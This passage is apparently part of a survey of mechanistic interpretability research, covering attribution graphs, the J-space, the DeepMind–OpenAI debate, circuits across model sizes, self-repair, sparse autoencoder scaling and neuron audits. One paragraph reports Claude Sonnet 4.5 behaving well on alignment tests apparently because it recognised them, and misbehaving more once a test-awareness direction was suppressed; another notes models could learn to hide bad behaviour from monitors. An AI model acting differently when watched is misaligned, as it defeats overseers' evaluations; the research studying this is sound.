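In the third case, some features matter because they are inactive. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default in conversations, and features for well-known names suppress them. By altering these features, the researchers could make the model invent an answer or decline a question it could have answered. Some evidence suggests that the same circuit caused a real error, in which the model attributed the wrong paper to a researcher with a familiar name. A graph shows only active features, so the researchers had to find the suppressed ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

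The checks on these accounts are good but not fully independent. The researchers fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions. However, their procedure holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so some effects inside the model are guaranteed to match the graph. Changes in the model's output are better evidence, and the researchers give these changes the most weight.

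Anthropic's researchers estimated that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even those accounts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In 2025, Anthropic said that analysing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is how attention patterns are formed. Holding these patterns fixed means that a graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at "Aunt". The graph traced the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but missed the induction mechanism, one of the best-understood circuits in the field. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also left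 out how the model selected 1945 from the three dates.

Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the model's computation. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused it, but they could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. A transcoder trained on ordinary text will tend to do worst on strange inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

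A replacement model can also produce the right activations through different computations from the original model's. The researchers tested for this by making matching changes to both models and comparing the effects. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of this difference comes from making the graphs easier to read. Cross-layer features shorten the average path through a graph to 2.3 steps, from 3.7 with transcoders that each handle one layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the single-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version left out this interaction, which may well take place in the original model.

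### The J-space

More recent work looks for structure that holds across many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here showing how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer. The researchers averaged this matrix over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions in the text:

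J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction to an activation makes the model, on average, more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. The J-space is the set of activations that are combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

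In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers then repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, a much broader test of two-step reasoning than the single graph about Dallas, and drew each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

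Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the answer to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, which the model still did in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests.

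The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but variance is a poor measure of importance. When the researchers split the model's representations of intermediate concepts in two, the part inside the J-space typically held 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed 61% of answers, while swapping the rest changed 28%. The J-space therefore seems to be a small part of the model that matters a great deal for some kinds of reasoning. Most of what goes into writing fluent text happens outside the J-space, and the lens does not explain it. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss important ones that do not.

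### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Results like these can support different research plans. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned from complete reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working on specific safety problems and judging methods by their performance on measurable tasks.

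Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and came to think that nobody knew how useful a somewhat lower error was. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Results on making models unlearn things were also poor. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, but the team decided that this did not justify the field's level of investment. Larger dictionaries captured concepts that smaller ones had missed, but the approximation error showed no sign of going away.

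The team's other reasons concern the models themselves. Features can be in superposition across several layers, and self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Many of the behaviours that now matter most also unfold over long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, whereas an attribution graph explains the choice of one token. The team does not give lack of access to training data as a reason, and Google DeepMind mentions its access to frontier models and their data as an advantage. This is some evidence that data access alone would not make these models explicable.

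The DeepMind team's main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of certain alignment tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, obtained by contrasting a pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and autoencoder features worked no better than the simple contrast. The direction might itself have contained something that caused misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but calls it an important confound to check.

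Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team says that it is, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse engineering. It does not want everyone else to stop pursuing that goal, and it does not rule out that the goal could be reached with more time.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, that the larger goal is making measurable progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI found these circuits in models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest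 available tests. He sees this as a reason to improve the methods step by step on weaker tests, and thinks researchers would learn a lot from a fully interpretable GPT-1 about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Others defended the ambitious aim on different grounds. One commenter on Gao's post argued that relying on a simple internal signal of bad behaviour creates pressure for models to hide it, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade. A critic of DeepMind's post doubted that anyone can plan important discoveries by their expected use, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, argues that each side has identified something important and missed something else.

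Neither side thinks that anyone is close to fully explaining a production model, but they disagree about where researchers should put their effort next. DeepMind's results are strong evidence against treating sparse autoencoders as a general solution, but weaker evidence against the goal of full explanation, because there are other ways to divide a model into parts.

### From one case to the rest of the model

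DeepMind's team suspects that readable structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, but that a long tail of messy heuristics also matters for performance. If so, successful case studies come disproportionately from the readable part. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe their cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. The rhyming couplet, for example, shows that a model trained to predict the next token can prepare for later ones, but not how often it does so.

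Extending an explanation to new prompts takes further work, even when the behaviour looks the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Several features seemed to mean "say 'during'", but each was active on only some of the twelve. The Dallas circuit generalised better, though when the researchers replaced Texas with places that are not US states, they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly to change the answer.

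A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide a map of the whole replacement model. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections hard to understand, partly because superposition creates many that have little to do with what the model computes on real text. The connections were much easier to understand within narrow domains, such as adding small numbers.

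The gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. Researchers can show that a hidden goal exists by finding it in one case, but if they find none in many cases, it could still lie in the error terms, in the attention patterns or in prompts that nobody tried. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method found no problem in a model, they would become only slightly more confident that the model was safe.

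## The same analysis repeated on models of different sizes

Repeating one analysis on models of several sizes helps show what size itself changes, which case studies of single models cannot do. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. Size could widen this gap in three ways: a larger model has more parts, it may spread the same behaviour over more of them, and each experiment on it takes more compute. These need not occur together. If ten attention heads still produced most of a behaviour in a model with thousands of heads, and researchers could find those ten with little compute, the other heads would hardly matter to explaining it.

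The number of pairs of attention heads that could interact grows much faster than the number of heads. A head can only influence heads in later layers, so the two heads in a pair must come from different layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 66 pairs of layers (12 × 11 / 2) and 144 pairs of heads for each (12 × 12), or 9,504 in total. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 3,160 pairs of layers and 4,096 pairs of heads for each, or 12,943,360 in total. The larger model has about 36 times as many heads but about 1,360 times as many pairs. Most pairs probably contribute little to any one behaviour, so a good search method could avoid testing nearly all of them.

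### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Comparisons usually start with a circuit in GPT-2 small that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple rule is enough to do this: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out most of the task.

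1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one head sends directly to chosen later components. When they replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original difference between the two names' logits.

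Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit was complete, the two should then do equally badly. They stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but with a targeted search the researchers found sets of heads for which the gap was almost as large as the original logit difference. So the circuit was missing something important, even for one behaviour in a model with 117 million parameters, and it also left the MLPs unexplained.

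The circuit still led to a good prediction. If the model relies on spotting a repeated name, mentioning Mary again before the last sentence should confuse it. Adding that mention raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John did not raise it. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit. The task remains a common test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on the same model, partly because researchers can compare new findings with the known circuit. Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 medium and again found that few heads directly affected the output, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

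### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and the 80 layers of 64 heads used in the arithmetic above. They studied how it chooses the letter A, B, C or D when answering multiple-choice questions. Smaller models were unsuitable for this analysis because versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 25% and 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 68% for the full-sized model. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models fail because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard to learn, which would mean that even this apparent effect of size depends partly on data.

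The researchers succeeded in finding the important components. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate all the direct contributions to the answer from a single run on each prompt. Out of 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then copied the activations of these 45 from a prompt with one correct letter into a run on a prompt with a different correct letter, and the model mostly switched its answer to the first prompt's letter.

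The heads among them worked in different ways. "Correct letter" heads attended to the label of the right answer and copied it. Others mostly attended to one particular letter, whatever the answer was, or spread their attention evenly over all four. Good performance on the test therefore came from a mixture of general and quite specialised parts.

Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to describe which features the correct letter heads used. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions represented an item's position in a list. If so, the labels should not matter. Changing the punctuation between answers made little difference, as expected. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly and the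 heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers wrote the mechanism as a few lines of pseudocode, but concluded that its variable names were right only to a first approximation. The pseudocode cannot be used to predict how the heads would treat a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

Lieberum and colleagues did not compare their model with a smaller one, so their study is weak evidence that large models are harder to describe, though it is often read that way. Wang and colleagues could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small either, and Lieberum and colleagues tested their description on a wider range of altered prompts. The methods for locating components did work at 70 billion parameters, at least for the last steps of one behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues left most of the circuit unexplored, including how the model determines the correct answer, and found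 the manual part of the work very labour-intensive.

### Four tasks across the Pythia family

The Pythia models allow a better comparison because all sizes were trained on the same text. Each model also has 154 saved checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, matching a pronoun to a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

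Tigges and colleagues automated the circuit search by using gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, then keeping the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. This takes a fixed number of passes through the model, whereas patching connections individually takes more passes as the model grows. Each pass still requires more computation in a larger model, so they left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the search.

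Every Pythia model from 160 million parameters up used much the same algorithm for indirect objects as GPT-2 small. Name-mover heads appeared at a similar point in training across sizes, after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, did not use duplicate-token heads. One type of head hurts performance on the task in GPT-2 small by lowering the logit of the right name, but helps in Pythia by lowering that of the wrong name.

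The algorithm was more stable during training than the set of heads that implemented it. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model's performance did not suffer. An explanation that lists particular heads can therefore become incorrect as training continues, while a description of the algorithm remains correct.

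Larger models spread these behaviours over more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks, so better performance does not explain the correlation. The wider spread might be related to why the largest of the three Qwen2.5 models was least affected by losing its induction heads.

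However, some results were more favourable in larger models. Circuits in the larger Pythia models tended to change less during training. The J-space swaps described earlier succeeded more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, although those two models may differ in many ways besides size.

The Pythia study is good evidence that size alone need not change the algorithm a model uses for a simple task. It is weaker evidence about tasks that only large models can do, because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do. They expect that harder tasks could show a different pattern, because such tasks may allow more varied solutions. The evidence is also limited to models that share an architecture and training setup. The shared training data may be why the circuits appear at similar times, since Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently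 useful skills first.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup name movers, had started copying the name. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

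To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the head and let everything after it respond. In an example from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference between the actual change and the expected one:

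−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Self-repair can occur without another component taking over the head's job. If one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Another cause is the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

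They also found self-repair when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. The neurons responsible also differed between prompts.

Self-repair can make a head seem less important under ablation than it is. Rushing and Nanda think this does only limited damage to circuit research, because a few components are so much more important than the rest that they usually stand out even after some repair. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline cases.

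One way to find backups is to ablate heads together. Testing every pair of heads in different layers on one prompt would take about 9,500 runs of GPT-2 small, which is feasible, but nearly 13 million runs of a model shaped like Chinchilla. Self-repair is not a product of size, since GPT-2 small has it too, but dealing with it takes much more computation in larger models.

Something similar seems to happen without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the one added by the next layer. If layers only contributed new information or reinforced what was there, the cosine similarity between the two vectors should be around zero or positive. In five of the seven open model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average similarity of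 about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. Untrained models do not show this pattern. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate features and the next layers removing the unsuitable ones. A feature found in one layer's output may therefore be largely gone a layer later. The pattern held across model sizes but was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because of how those models use dropout. Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2, so some differences between GPT-2 and today's large models may come from design rather than size.

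### Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

Knowing which heads pass information along does not tell researchers what the information is, and sparse autoencoders are meant to help with that. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how their error depends on size. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models of increasing size that ended with GPT-4. The error L followed a regular pattern in the number of features in the dictionary, n, and the number allowed to be active at once, k:

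L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while B stays the same. An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. Putting k = 128 into the formula they fitted for GPT-4 gives approximately

L = 2.1 · n^(−0.22) + 0.18

Doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 14%. At 16 million features, the size of the largest autoencoder in the study, that term has fallen to 0.05, and the constant makes up more than three quarters of the remaining error. Quadrupling the number of active features, from k = 32 to k = 128, lowers the constant only from about 0.20 to 0.18 and makes each activation harder to explain.

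Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Because these models shared an architecture and training setup, the result is fairly direct evidence that size makes at least this method harder to apply.

The error also makes the model's predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common alternative measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much harm that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

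### The error that remains

Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter", though the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use the term for several different quantities. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error. This predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which makes sense if it contains features the autoencoder has not yet learned.

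The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the number of features grew by orders of magnitude, provided the number active at once stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret. The nonlinear part hurt the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size, so it was not just harmless noise. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

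One explanation is that some activations lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few fixed directions approximates poorly. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometric Wall* with 844 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted this variation better than the layer's depth did. They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces, where they could vary the geometry directly. A surface's number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary they tried.

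The title is somewhat stronger than this evidence can support. Most of the Gemma layers had autoencoders in too few sizes to estimate a constant error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that a curved surface may need more and more features for a closer approximation, so curvature alone does not prove that some error must remain. The constant in Gao and colleagues' formula calls for the same caution, because it is extrapolated from the dictionaries they trained and is not a proven limit on every method. Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error by using features from earlier parts of the model, which worked better than searching harder for the best combination of features in the existing dictionary.

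## Audits of single neurons and the dispute over how readable they are

Studying neurons directly avoids the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, because neurons are the units the MLP layers compute with. Researchers mostly abandoned this approach because too many neurons seemed uninterpretable, but in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued that this was premature.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

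Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in its last layer seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of features, so almost none were easy to interpret. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve, and published the circuit as an example of superposition.

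Language models looked even less promising. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two results from 2023. For Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata had also started a project at OpenAI in which language models wrote explanations of neurons, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

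In 2023 Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features of a text from the activations of a small number of neurons, sometimes only one. The single-neuron classifiers let them locate neurons that were highly relevant to one feature. Early layers seemed to represent features with combinations of neurons in superposition, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to particular features. In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits made directly of neurons.

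### InceptionV1 with a newer architecture

Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published the essay on 15 October 2026. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. No later neuron reads the combination of the car feature and the dog neurons, so nothing was hidden there. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

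The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the network's size and training images the same but added newer architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained one. Cammarata argues that flaws in the old architecture had overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools for studying neurons made the result look worse than it was.

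This comparison weakens an earlier argument for superposition. To support their toy model, Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that polysemantic neurons are more common in InceptionV1's later layers, which detect rarer things. But the retrained network learned from the same images, where those things were just as rare, and its mixed neurons almost disappeared. So rarity cannot be the whole cause. The toy model still holds, since it shows only that superposition can occur, but one of the main examples from a real network now has a competing explanation. The result also suggests that some of what makes a network hard to read comes from its design rather than its data or size.

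Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. All this concerns image models, and the person who judged the neurons readable also proposed the theory.

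### Recursive generalization

Many neurons in language models still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take it for an arbitrary mixture.

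Under superposition, things share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other. Many other groupings would work almost equally well, so one can't learn anything about the things from how they are grouped. Under recursive generalization, each new role is close to an earlier one, so the grouping makes sense once one knows the neuron's history. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and found that even the least readable neurons took on roles close to their earlier ones during training.

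It is easy to invent a connection between two things after the fact, so an account of this kind needs evidence from training. Cammarata watched neurons develop, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible link found after training. Outsiders cannot do the same for most production models, which do not come with the saved checkpoints they would need.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The neurons in many newer language models work slightly differently from the simple kind described earlier. They multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

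a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it. These two directions may have different roles. Auditors call them the neuron's poles and describe each separately.

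In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the poles do one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and the auditors do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

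These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to occur where the next word was "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata puts little weight on the 90% figure and says in a footnote that it is in the essay because early readers wanted a number.

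The rise from 1.7% to 90% is a badly confounded measure of progress, because the models are different, the tools are better and the standards for success have changed. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes the same kind of neuron less optimistically. It treats many neurons in language models as polysemantic and improves automated descriptions by splitting each neuron's activations into several meanings. The percentage also depends on whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning with an offshoot or as two meanings, which is partly a choice of words.

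### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token. (Tigges also led the comparison of circuits across the Pythia models.)

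They began by testing how many neurons matter at once. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence seems to come from its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, researchers lose little by describing only what a neuron does when it is strongly active.

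Tigges and colleagues call the effect of this removal modest, but a small change in loss can matter more than it appears to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about sparse autoencoders, noting that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq preferred to convert the damage into training compute, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, and estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available typically wasted more than 90% of that compute. A 2.9% rise is probably much less serious, but it could still mean a noticeable loss of ability. It is also an average, so errors on unusual inputs could be larger.

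### Testing descriptions of neurons

A neuron can do the same job in two texts that look unrelated. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped activations with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. For example, one neuron deals mainly with Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

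AI research agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

1. A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active somewhere in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, for passages where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have undone.
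3. A model used the description to write new text, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass because a random passage is rarely related to a neuron's subject. The description "US states" might pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. The second test is much more convincing because the predicted values have to work inside the model, but it covers strong activations, where descriptions are most accurate.

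Good descriptions can mislead researchers if they are the only evidence. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the large number of comparisons they were making. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of similar errors in interpreting neural networks, since several methods, even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which is the right kind of control for the claim that neurons are special.

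### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Researchers can also describe a neuron by its effect on the model instead of by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, the tool behind the J-space, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

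A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to examine a neuron's effect on the output as well as its inputs. It is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

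Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, but moving outputs between layers suggested that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that this was true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. However, most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

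The 1% figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts a neuron adds at the same time, while Cammarata counted the jobs a neuron's pole has across many texts. The Jacobian lens's restriction to single-token concepts applies here too.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. They selected neurons from their descriptions, their most activating passages and their effects on the output, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. These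 results are useful by the pragmatic standard that Google DeepMind's team proposed, and they don't require a full explanation of any model.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues ran their removal test on only one model, so it could not show the effect of size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including 17 ordinary "dense" models and six mixtures of experts. It measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

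Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
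|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model itself. That is mildly good news for anyone hoping to explain large models, but following the computation for one token still means tracking far more neurons in a larger model. The fixed limit on the percentage rise in loss may also make larger models look easier to explain than they are. They start with a lower loss, and by Bushnaq's argument the same percentage rise then tends to mean a bigger drop in ability.

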